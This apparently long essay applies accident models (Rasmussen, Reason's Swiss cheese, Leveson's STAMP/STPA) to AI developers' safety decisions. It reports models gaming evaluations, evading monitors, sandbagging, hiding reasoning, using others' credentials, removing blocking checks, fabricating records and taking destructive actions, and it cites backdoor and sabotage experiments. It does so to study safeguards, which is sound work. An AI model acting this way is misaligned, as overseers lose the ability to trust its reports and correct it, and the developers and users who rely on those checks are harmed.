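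Evaluation awareness can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. This makes the AISI exercise hard to interpret. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and if it attacked only targets it correctly judged to be fake, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted.

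A test that exaggerates the danger may not lead to more cautious decisions when managers are under pressure to launch. They can attribute a bad result to the model misunderstanding the test, and they will sometimes be right.

### What a passed test is worth

How much a pass should reassure a developer depends on what share of misaligned systems the test would catch. Suppose the developer puts the chance that a new system is misaligned at 10 per cent, and the test never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be misaligned. A test that catches 30 per cent of those passes the other 70, along with all 900 aligned systems. The chance that a system that passed is misaligned is therefore 70 ÷ 970, or about 7.2 per cent. A test that catches 95 per cent passes only 5 misaligned systems, and the chance falls to 5 ÷ 905, or about 0.6 per cent.

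If p is the probability of misalignment before the test and c is the share of misaligned systems that the test catches, the probability after a pass is p(1 − c) ÷ (1 − pc). A developer with evidence of misalignment should start well above 10 per cent, so the table includes a starting point of 50 per cent.

| Tests passed | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One that catches 30% | 7.2% | 41% |
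| One that catches 95% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Ten that each catch 30%, independently | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Ten that each catch the same 30% | 7.2% | 41% |

Ten weak tests are more useful than one strong test if they miss different systems, but if they all miss the same ones, they are no more useful than a single weak test. A system that recognises tests in general could pass all ten for that reason, much as falling behind schedule can cause all of a plant's safeguards to fail together.

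The developer does not know the catch rate. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against numerical risk estimates partly because tests of what models tend to do are still too immature to give reliable inputs. Apollo had three days to test Astra and found high rates of awareness, so it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. In the calculation, a pass should therefore leave the probability close to where it started.

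A pass also looks the same on launch day whether the test catches 30 per cent of misaligned systems or 95 per cent. The stronger test costs more and is more likely to delay the release, so a manager who sees only the result has an incentive to choose the weaker one. The calculation treats misalignment as all or nothing, although a real system may behave well in most circumstances and badly in a few. Even so, a manager who asks for the catch rate as well as the result will learn much more about the remaining risk.

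### How much written reasoning reveals

Developers have also tried to detect the boundary by reading the reasoning a model writes while it works. A monitor, usually another AI model, checks this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It can sometimes distinguish a deliberate act from a mistake when the two would otherwise look the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor.

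To measure this, OpenAI had a monitor answer questions about what a model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw the reasoning alone, the actions alone or everything. When it saw only the reasoning, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and left out more of the evidence. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer. When it saw everything, the monitor still did worse on Astra at most lengths, although it did better with the actions alone.

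OpenAI also tested how well models can control their written reasoning. Each task combined an exam question with an arbitrary instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to tailor it to a monitor. Astra can also complete many more tasks without any written reasoning, in which case a monitor can examine only its actions.

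Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to, including by deliberately doing badly on tests of its abilities. It sometimes tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew a monitor was present, which Sol did not do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that takes extended thought should remain easier to detect.

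OpenAI justified releasing Astra despite the decline by pointing to alignment tests in which Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol. But evaluation awareness makes those tests harder to interpret, and OpenAI measures that awareness mostly by reading the model's reasoning. If Astra writes down less of what affects its behaviour, it may also write down less of its evaluation awareness, so neither the tests nor the written reasoning can fully make up for the weakness of the other.

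OpenAI has committed not to accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. Such a limit could serve as the explicit boundary that Rasmussen recommends, but only if OpenAI sets it as a number before a release date depends on it.

### Where the boundary does show

Developers have several ways to find parts of the boundary, so the premises don't justify concluding that a developer will feel no resistance at all.

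Incidents in use are the hardest to dismiss. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, "very low". By September the company had raised its rating to "low" for newer models, attributing the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with "low" for that autumn's successor. Anthropic had thus changed its perceived boundary in response to events. However, an incident reveals a boundary only after somebody has crossed it, and only if somebody notices. Managers learned little, for example, from the open-door sailings before the Zeebrugge disaster.

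OpenAI also looks for failures before they become incidents. It uses auditing agents, which are AI systems that use large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. According to Infobae, the agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. A search like this can prove that a problem exists. If it finds nothing, the model has passed another test, but as with the other tests, we still need to know how much of the existing misbehaviour the search would catch.

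Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could avoid relying on written reasoning. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity at the time indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. In the same report, Anthropic said that the model did not always put its awareness of being evaluated into words. Internal activity can therefore reveal things that a monitor of written reasoning would miss. But researchers have to infer what a pattern of activity means, and they may miss patterns they have not learned to look for.

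A fall in detected misalignment is encouraging, but some of it may come from weaker detection. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Sol and Astra redo the last step in a simulated workspace. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. OpenAI identified misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less. If Astra actually misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor must have been less than half as good at catching Astra's severe actions as Sol's.

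That seems unlikely, because Astra also did better in a simulated workplace where the models were judged by outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. Sol produced a bad outcome in 18.8 per cent of cases and Astra in 3.4 per cent. But a lower rate does not always mean less harm. At 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags. A developer encouraged by the improvement may give the system more work and wider access, much as ship captains used radar to keep up speed in fog.

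The catch rate is easiest to study when researchers know in advance what a test should find. They can deliberately build a misaligned model and see whether the test exposes it. OpenAI did something similar when it instructed Astra to carry out hidden sabotage alongside a normal coding task, in an isolated copy of parts of OpenAI's systems. A sensitive monitor with access to the full record caught almost all of the successful sabotage. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage its highest priority, the level that calls in the security team.

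OpenAI could fix a gap like that before relying on the alarm, just as a ferry company can open a door on purpose to see whether the light comes on. But a monitor that catches sabotage a model was told to commit may still miss sabotage that arises from training, because nobody knows how similar the two are.

### A system that adapts to its overseers

The ferry comparison no longer holds if the system behaves differently when it is inspected. Suppose a crew forgets to close the door on one departure in a hundred, and an inspector watches one departure in ten, chosen at random. Over 1,000 departures, the inspector watches 100 and should see about one open door. If the crew leaves the door open only when no inspector is present, the inspector will see none, no matter how long the inspections continue.

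Rasmussen's model, like most accident models, assumes failures more like the forgetful crew's lapses, which are unrelated to weaknesses in the other safeguards. People at work also share an interest in avoiding the accident. The crew of the Herald, for example, were on board when it capsized. An AI system that pursued other ends might not share that interest, and it could choose to act when several safeguards were weak at once.

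Carlucci and colleagues met this limit when choosing methods for analysing AI coding agents inside an AI developer. They set aside HAZOP, in which engineers go through a plant section by section and ask how each could depart from its intended operation. One reason was that it assumes "clear design intent rather than adversarial dynamics". The same objection applies to any account that assumes the hazard stays the same while people look for it.

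People mislead their overseers too, as when staff on NOAA N Prime stamped paperwork without doing the checks. Accident models can handle this because investigators can usually work out why people did it, and managers can then change the incentives or check the work directly. With an AI system, the motive is among the things the developer does not know.

A system can also adapt to its overseers without intending to, because training strengthens whatever scores well. If graders cannot distinguish good behaviour from behaviour that merely looks good, training strengthens both. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its written reasoning increased during training, although the company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. This resembles migration, because steady pressure produced a change that nobody had chosen.

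The evidence so far does not establish that Astra is a strategic adversary. Most of its evasion followed instructions to evade. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI's monitor found no action that was part of a broader misaligned plan, though a monitor is least reliable against a system that is good at hiding one. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to models that are too eager to finish a task and treat anything not forbidden as permitted. This resembles the behaviour Rasmussen described, and clearer limits and better feedback should help with it. If a system looks for gaps in its oversight, developers also need to test each safeguard against an opponent who is trying to get past it, as is done in computer security.

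## Reason's organizational accident: production against protection

A developer that does not fully trust any one test or monitor will usually add others. Nuclear plants and airlines adopted multiple safeguards long ago, and the British psychologist James Reason studied how accidents still happen there. He called them organizational accidents because they have many causes and involve people at several levels of a company. They differ from individual accidents, such as a fall from a ladder, in which the person who slips is often the only one hurt. Reason's account overlaps with Rasmussen's but explains more fully why managers who want both output and safety tend to get less safety than they intended.

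### Active failures and latent conditions

*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes two ways in which people contribute to accidents. An active failure is an error or a broken rule that has an immediate bad effect. It usually comes from someone in direct contact with the hazard, such as a pilot or a control-room operator. A latent failure is a decision or action that does no harm until it combines with something else, such as an active failure, a technical fault or unusual weather. Designers, executives, regulators and maintenance staff are the most likely sources. Reason later changed the term to "latent condition" because a decision can weaken a system without having been a mistake.

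Reason's early evidence came from the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and assigned them 387 root causes. Reason calculated that at least 92 per cent of the causes were man-made, but that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent. The 8 per cent figure matches the share that the institute attributed to people not following procedures. Faulty procedures and documents accounted for nearly three times as many causes. These counts support looking beyond the operators, but they depend on how far back the analysts traced each event. Lack of knowledge or training, for example, was another large category, and an analyst could attribute it either to the operator or to the company.

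### Two pathways from a decision to an accident

In the longer of Reason's two pathways, a decision by senior managers leads to an accident by changing working conditions. Departments turn the decision into thin staffing, poor training or a tight schedule. People then work tired or in a hurry, and eventually somebody makes an error that the defences fail to stop. In the shorter pathway, a decision can weaken the defences directly. Reason's *Human error* (2000) gives the examples of alarms that staff cannot trust and procedures that nobody can follow.

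The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, illustrates the shorter pathway with the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. He points out that no unsafe act by either crew contributed. Managers had made the critical decisions before launch.

Both pathways led to the Zeebrugge disaster. The pressure to sail early made it more likely that somebody would leave the doors open, and the refusal to fit an indicator light meant the captain would get no warning. Extra crew would have made the error less likely, but the captain would still have had no way to see it.

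Reason prefers to correct latent conditions because a single condition can produce many different errors. A poorly trained crew might forget to close the doors one day and overload the ship the next. Managers who respond to each error separately, with a new rule or a reprimand, leave the underlying condition in place.

### The Swiss cheese picture

Reason's best-known drawing shows an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another, with holes representing weaknesses. Holes made by active failures usually close quickly, while those made by latent conditions can stay open for years. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

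*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the drawing to an evening in 1987, when Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched it on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. The Australian investigator Rob Lee suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s, and Reason published the familiar version in a medical journal in 2000.

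The simple drawing leaves out much of the theory. Reason had also published a fuller drawing in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), and Hopkins compares the two. Beneath the safeguards, the fuller drawing shows the workplace and the organisation, with both pathways leading up from them. The simple drawing doesn't show where the holes come from, or that they open, close and move, as Reason insists they do.

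Thomas Perneger surveyed health professionals who were comfortable with the Swiss cheese picture and found that many misread it. Larouzee and Le Coze report that only 30 per cent recognised an active error as one of the holes. About half thought the arrow through the cheese led to an error rather than to the accident.

### Why production tends to win

Every organisation has to divide limited money, time and people between production and protection. Reason accepts that the two are compatible in the long run, but in the short run they compete, and production has two advantages. First, spending on production has fairly predictable results, whereas accidents depend so much on chance that spending on safety may make no visible difference for years. Second, production figures arrive quickly and are easy to interpret, while safety figures arrive irregularly, consist mostly of bad news and are often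 misleading. Managers may not find safety figures compelling until after a serious accident.

Suppose a plant has a 1 per cent chance of a major accident each year, and a cut in maintenance doubles it. The saving appears in the next month's accounts, but the chance of five years without an accident falls only from about 95 to 90 per cent. A manager who initially thought the cut was equally likely to have doubled the risk or left it unchanged should still put the chance that it doubled at about 49 per cent after five years without an accident. Those years feel like proof that the cut was harmless, but they are very weak evidence of it.

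Managers can also explain away the bad news that does reach them. Reason describes how they blame a poor safety record on careless operators, then reassure themselves by listing the safety devices they have installed.

The anthropologist Constance Perin called the gradual loss of safeguards during years without accidents "the case of the unrocked boat". Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, applies her phrase to the collapse of Barings, a British bank. Shortly before the collapse, managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in their Singapore office's dealings, but they were not alarmed enough to resolve the discrepancy. The group treasurer later admitted that there was no excuse for not giving the matter the highest priority, "but there was always something else more pressing".

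Reason's oldest case comes from the Royal Navy. Between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, Britain was not at war with any major power, and steam was replacing sail, so officers had to find work for sailors who no longer had sails to mend. Ships competed to have the brightest metal and glossiest paint. Crews took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they shone but no longer kept water out. Captains bought paint and polish with their own money because a sparkling ship was the main way to gain promotion.

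The case fits Reason's argument about feedback. An admiral could see at a glance that a door shone, but only a flood would show that it leaked. Cost-cutting alone does not explain the case, because the Navy was not short of time or money. Any visible, rewarded result can displace protection, even if it is not output in the commercial sense.

According to *In Search of Safety* (Reason, 2008), senior managers tend to spend on safety after an accident or near miss, which makes the organisation more resistant to its hazards, but later "forget to be afraid" and return the money and people to production. Where accidents are already rare, two companies with equally clean records may differ greatly in how vulnerable they are, and neither may know it. Reason therefore advises managers to treat a long quiet period as a time of heightened danger and to review their defences during it.

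Organisations can also use a new safety device to increase output. In 1815 Humphry Davy invented a lamp for miners that burned below the ignition point of methane. According to *the story of the davy lamp* (2016), a blog post that retells a passage from a popular book on resilience, miners had previously treated some areas as off limits, and the lamp made mining more dangerous overall. Suppose the lamp cut the chance of an explosion on each shift in a gassy area to a third, but mine owners then sent men there four times as often. Explosions would rise by a third, even though each shift was safer. The post gives no accident figures, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the claim that mining as a whole became more dangerous.

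Dekker's *Production and safety are not opposites* rejects the idea of a trade-off and describes a site in Western Australia where safety figures improved as production rose. One site cannot show which caused which, since good management might improve both. If the figures count everyday injuries, they also reveal little about rare disasters. The example counts against any claim that more output always means less safety, but Reason's argument does not depend on that claim. It assumes only that production and safety compete for resources, and that managers can see the results of one much sooner than those of the other.

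### When safeguards share a weakness

Defences rarely fail together if each has different causes of failure. Reason argues that an organisation's culture is the only influence widespread enough to weaken every defence at once. Managers who care little about safety may cut training, postpone maintenance and ignore alarms in the same year.

Suppose a developer has three safeguards against a harmful action, and each misses 10 per cent of cases. If they fail independently, all three miss 1 case in 1,000. Now suppose that a shared weakness disables all three in 5 per cent of cases, and that they work as before in the rest. The share of cases that gets through is s + (1 − s) × mⁿ, where s is the share in which the weakness applies, m is each safeguard's miss rate in the other cases and n is the number of safeguards.

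| Safeguards | Cases that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent ones that each miss 10% | 1 |
| The same three with the shared weakness | 51 |
| A fourth that misses 10% and has the same weakness | 50 |
| Instead, a fourth that misses 50% but lacks the weakness | 25 |

However many similar safeguards the developer adds, the figure cannot fall below 50. A mediocre safeguard of a different kind halves it.

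Testing each safeguard separately would not expose the problem, because a safeguard's miss rate does not show whether it misses the same cases as the others. The developer would have to run all three on the same cases and count how often they fail together.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine seven alignment techniques and ask which are likely to fail together. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's outputs and training makes the system produce more of what they rate highly. A second technique replaces the human raters with an AI system. A third uses a weak supervisor to train a stronger system, in the hope that it will outperform its teacher. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns of internal activity that correspond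 to concepts such as honesty. The table gives Dung and Mai's judgement of which conditions could cause these five to fail.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer will not pay for safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The system pretends to be aligned from early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
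| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a developer combined human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, five of the conditions could each defeat all three safeguards. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading system.

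The remaining two techniques are expensive. In iterated amplification, a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and the developer trains a stronger system on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai list few failure conditions for these two techniques in their table, but in the accompanying discussion they treat deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, and extreme abilities as a problem for Scientist AI.

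All these judgements are theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them highly uncertain. A "yes" for two techniques means that the same condition threatens both, but doesn't show that they would fail on the same occasion. Dung and Mai cite some experimental evidence of joint failure from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in their instructions. The hidden behaviour could survive human feedback, training on good examples and training against attacks, used together. Because the researchers planted this behaviour, the experiment cannot show how often it arises in ordinary training.

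Dung and Mai don't analyze monitoring and safety tests, but they consider them promising additions because these methods work differently. The evidence on Astra is a reason for caution about that, because OpenAI's monitoring and its interpretation of alignment tests both depend partly on the model's written reasoning.

Dung and Mai's results also suggest that competitive pressure may leave a developer with many similar safeguards, whose number would look reassuring even though they could fail together. They expect private developers to avoid expensive techniques for fear of falling behind. The cheap techniques mostly build on the same training process, so they share most of their failure conditions.

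### Objections to Swiss cheese

Leveson dismisses the Swiss cheese model as another row of falling dominoes, an objection tied to her own model, STAMP. Hopkins replies that each falling domino is enough to topple the next, while a hole in one slice does nothing to the slice behind it. In the Swiss cheese model, each failure is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient. This answers Leveson's objection as long as the safeguards are separate. But Hopkins concedes that real safeguards often depend on one another, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest. He does not blame the model for this, and Reason certainly knew that a poor culture could affect every slice. However, the drawing alone gives readers no reason to look for such connections.

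The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel accepts that the model combines several causes but still considers it linear, because influence runs one way along the arrow. Rasmussen's model includes feedback, since a shortcut that does no harm today makes people more willing to take it tomorrow. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that critics attack only the 2000 drawing, and that a 1995 version had arrows running in both directions between levels of the organisation. That version is good evidence that Reason understood the feedback, but he soon abandoned it, so it has had little effect on how people use the model.

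Other critics find the Swiss cheese model too general to apply, since it does not tell an investigator what counts as a slice or a hole. *Hot cheese*, an article that proposes a more flexible alternative, still attributes the metaphor's growing use to its clarity. Larouzee and Le Coze see the vagueness as an advantage, because it lets engineers, managers and regulators discuss safety using the same picture. Perneger's survey weakens that defence, because people who share a picture may still disagree about what it means.

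Reason himself was troubled that almost any investigation will find latent conditions, and that deeper investigations find more. Finding one therefore does little to establish that it caused the accident. In 1997 he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes distant in time and place. Young and colleagues later warned that investigators could end up looking for managers to blame when ordinary human error had been the main factor.

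Reason had proposed a test in 1990. He compared latent conditions to germs already present in a body, and said the comparison would fail if investigators could identify the conditions only in hindsight. He wanted general indicators of an organisation's health that predicted accidents across many kinds of system. He cited a study by Urban Kjellén in which the quality of a company's safety information was the second-best way to tell safe companies from unsafe ones, after senior managers' concern for safety. The study offers the kind of evidence Reason's test calls for, but it covered only six firms.

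Reason later conceded that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model and said he had never intended it as a scientific model that could be tested that way. Larouzee and Le Coze accept this and judge the model by its usefulness, saying it helped shift attention from individual workers to whole organisations. They also suggest that some critics have rival methods to sell, though Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting business too. Even if the drawing is useful without being testable, the claim that latent conditions predict accidents can be tested, and the case for spending money on those conditions before anything goes wrong depends on that claim.

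### Latent conditions at an AI developer

It is easy to call a past decision a latent condition once something has gone wrong. The term is useful beforehand only if the person using it names a particular safeguard or working condition that the decision makes worse, so that others can check the claim. Several ordinary decisions at an AI developer would qualify as latent conditions by this test.

| Decision | Pathway | How it could contribute to an accident |
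|---|---|---|
| Announcing a release date before planning the tests | Workplace | Testers are short of time and accept an ambiguous result |
| Promoting people for launches but not for the problems they find | Workplace | Staff stop pursuing weak signs of misalignment |
| Using a close relative of the system to monitor it | Defences | Both overlook the same things, or the monitor colludes |
| Training with graders that reward answers for looking right | Defences | The system learns to satisfy checks that later safeguards also rely on |
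| Giving an internal system wide access so that it need not ask permission | Defences | Access limits no longer contain the damage |

Each of these decisions may be reasonable when managers make it. A related model may be the only affordable monitor, for example, and wide access may save engineers hours every day. Each is a latent condition because the harm it does depends on a later event, such as a system turning out to be misaligned.

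Once engineers have evidence of misalignment, the people who could act on the weakness know about it. Reason expects even well-run organisations to have gaps in their defences, and he distinguishes good cultures from bad ones by what managers do about the gaps they know of. A developer that records the evidence, assigns nobody to resolve it and proceeds with the launch is in much the same position as Barings was with its missing millions.

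## STAMP: accidents as a failure of control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. People and devices have to keep a process within certain limits, and accidents happen when their control is inadequate. Control can be inadequate even when every safeguard works, for example when a developer records evidence of misalignment but gives nobody the job of responding and the power to do so.

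### Accidents in which every part works

One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, so the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through a relief valve.

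Apart from the low oil, which did no harm in itself, everything worked as its designers intended, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. Leveson distinguishes reliability, the probability that a part does what its specification requires, from safety, which depends on how the parts act together. An engineer can test a valve's reliability on a bench, but needs to know what plant it will go into to judge whether it is safe.

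Backups can introduce new problems. NASA once flight-tested an experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control software, in case one contained an error. Every software problem in the tests came from the program added to manage the two versions, which was more complex than the control software itself.

Leveson's distinction is useful for AI because developers have no complete specification of how a trained model should behave. If a model deletes files that an engineer wanted to keep, people can argue indefinitely about whether the model failed. They can more easily agree that somebody should have prevented the deletion, and then ask who could have done so.

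### Constraints, controllers and beliefs

A safety constraint is a limit that a system's behaviour must respect to prevent a loss. For the reactor, the constraint was that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does. A controller is any person, organisation or device that enforces constraints. It issues control actions, such as opening a valve, and receives feedback about their effects. It also has a process model, which represents the state of what it controls and how that state can change. A thermostat's process model may contain only the temperature, while an air traffic controller's includes the positions of many aircraft and their pilots' intentions.

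Controllers form a hierarchy called a control structure. Executives control a safety team by giving it goals and a budget, and the team reports back to them. The team in turn controls what engineers may do. Leveson took this hierarchy from Rasmussen but drew separate ones for developing and operating a system. An aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines the assumptions behind its safety analysis, and the airlines have to report what happens in use. When an AI developer uses its own model internally, the same executives sit at the top of both hierarchies, and they want both the finished model and the benefits of using it.

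Leveson lists four conditions that any controller must meet, which she takes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. The table applies them to a safety team responsible for a model that works on a company's code.

| Condition | What the safety team needs | How it could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | The aim of keeping the model within what the safeguards can handle | Managers judge the team by whether launches happen on time |
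| The power to act | Authority to cut off the model's access | Only the head of product can approve an interruption |
| A model of the process | Accurate beliefs about what the model can reach and how it behaves | The team's beliefs date from the previous version |
| Observation | Timely records of what the model does | Some tools leave no record |

A controller can fail if it lacks any one of the four. The captain of the Herald of Free Enterprise had the goal of a safe departure and the power to delay it. But he could not see the bow doors, so his belief that they were closed went uncorrected.

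Feedback can also mislead by accurately reporting something other than what the operator needs to know. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator suggested that a valve had moved when it had not, because it was wired to show only that power had reached the valve. A developer makes a similar mistake if it treats a passed test as a direct observation of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

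### Four kinds of unsafe control action

Whether a control action is safe depends on the circumstances. Stopping a model is usually safe, for example, but it can do damage if the model is halfway through a delicate change. In Leveson's scheme, control actions can be unsafe in four ways.

| Kind | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes an action that is needed | The safety team leaves a model's access in place after the model has used someone else's password |
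| Somebody takes an action that creates a hazard | An engineer stops a model after it has deleted the old records but before it has written the new ones |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Executives approve internal use before the monitor has been tried on the new model |
| The action ends too soon or goes on too long | A temporary approval, granted until an audit is complete, stays in force for months |

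Deployment decisions often involve the last kind because managers tend to grant access for a period and then turn to other things. Carlucci and colleagues looked for unsafe versions of seven control actions at an AI developer, including changing a model's permissions, but listed none of this kind. This suggests that even systematic analysts can overlook how long a permission lasts.

### How economic pressure enters a control structure

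Rasmussen represents economic pressure as a force on an organisation's operating point. A STAMP diagram has no such force, so an analyst has to identify which part of a control loop the pressure has changed.

Production pressure often changes the goals that each level sets for the one below. If executives have promised a launch date, a safety team's practical goal may change from finding out whether a model is safe to showing that it is. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes how this happens in engineering. Fixing a flawed requirement late in a project can cost so much that the project fails, which creates strong pressure not to find major safety problems. Her example is a British Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review concluded that the people checking the aircraft's safety had concentrated on showing that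 it was safe rather than looking for unsafe features.

Pressure also reduces feedback. Inspections and reports cost money, and the people who need them may not want to hear the results. Leveson reports that managers at the Texas City oil refinery, where a major explosion later occurred, did not welcome reports of safety problems. Even if nobody cuts feedback, it can become inadequate as the amount of work grows. If reviewers can read 30 reports a week on an AI system's work, they can check 1 task in 100 when the system does 3,000 a week, but only 1 in 1,000 when it does 30,000. Automated monitors can pick out the most suspicious cases, but the reviewers then depend more on how well the monitors select them.

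Finally, the control structure can degrade through separate changes. Leveson writes that the safety margin at Bhopal shrank "without any particular single decision to do so". Each manager who postponed maintenance or cut staff changed one part of the structure, and nobody had to approve the combined result.

A Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands exploded in 2014 after a similarly unnoticed change. Tests had once shown that the plant's catalyst did not react with the liquid used to warm the reactors. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests, so designers and operators still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. Leveson does not attribute the missing tests to cost, so the case is evidence that control can decay unnoticed, but only weak evidence that economic pressure causes the decay.

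An analyst who thinks of a force will look for a counterforce, such as a safety campaign, while an analyst using STAMP will look for the particular goal, report or authority that has changed and try to repair it. The STAMP approach is more precise, but a control diagram alone doesn't explain why practice would move in one direction rather than another. For that, Leveson relies on Rasmussen's account of migration. She argues that because people are searching for more efficient ways to work, the movement should be predictable and perhaps controllable. When she and her colleagues studied contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Canada, they drew the intended control structure and then separately modelled how it had degraded.

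Leveson now lists production pressure among the "systemic" causes of accidents, along with complacency, poor feedback and badly managed change. Systemic causes are the conditions that let more immediate causes arise. She expects correcting them to bring the greatest benefit because each can contribute to many different accidents.

### Giving a new model access to internal code

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for applying STAMP before anything goes wrong. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe its four steps in a handbook for engineers. Suppose a developer has some evidence that a new model is misaligned, and its engineers want to let the model change the company's code. Several of the hazards and scenarios in the example below come from Carlucci and colleagues.

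The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as losing control of the company's code or having its secrets stolen. They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. A release of toxic gas is a hazard even if the wind carries it away from people. One hazard here is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. The corresponding constraint is that the safeguards must match or exceed the model's abilities at all times. A second constraint is that if the first one fails, the developer must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

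Leveson and Thomas warn against listing a defect in one component as a hazard. By this rule, misalignment is a possible cause of the hazard, and the hazard itself is that a model has access the safeguards cannot make safe. The developer can therefore start the analysis without knowing whether the model is misaligned.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. The safety team controls the engineers' permissions, the engineers direct the model, and the model changes the code. For each controller, the analysts write down its responsibilities, the information it needs to carry them out, and the feedback that would keep that information accurate. If the safety team is responsible for restricting a model that becomes too capable for its safeguards, the team needs to know how much misbehaviour those safeguards catch, so it needs results from tests in which people deliberately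 tried to get this version of the model past them. If nobody produces such results, the analysts have found a gap before considering any particular accident.

The third step is to find unsafe versions of each control action. The team could grant access before anyone has tested the monitor on the new model, grant more access than the work requires, or leave access in place after the work is finished. Refusing access can also be unsafe if engineers would then use an older model that behaves worse.

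In the last step, the analysts go through the control loop part by part and ask how each unsafe action could occur, or how a safe action could fail to take effect. The table gives one scenario for each of the four places where the loop can break, and a requirement that would address it.

| Where the loop breaks | Scenario | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | The head of safety knows the monitor is untested but would pay a personal price for a delay | Someone whose promotion does not depend on the launch makes the decision |
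| The feedback | The test results describe the previous version of the model | Approval lapses whenever the model changes |
| The delivery of the action | The team withdraws permission, but the model still holds a stored password | Withdrawing permission also cancels stored passwords |
| The response | The team stops the model after other programs have already used its code | Other programs cannot use the code until somebody has reviewed it |

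Economic pressure acts most directly on the decision in the first row. Carlucci and colleagues call this "incentive misalignment", meaning that a controller knows the safe action but taking it would hurt them or their organisation. Better tests would not solve this problem, because the controller already has the information.

STPA produces a list of conditions for granting access, and the developer still has to decide whether it can meet them. The analysts could conclude that no practical set of conditions would be enough, but if they do the analysis after executives have announced the launch, they are under the same pressure as the reviewers of the Nimrod. Leveson therefore wants engineers to begin STPA before they have a detailed design, when changes are still cheap.

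### The AI system as both controller and controlled process

The model in this example is both a controlled process, because engineers direct it, and a controller, because it changes the code. Many machines have both roles. Leveson and Thomas point out that an aircraft's automation carries out the pilots' commands and also issues its own to the brakes and other equipment.

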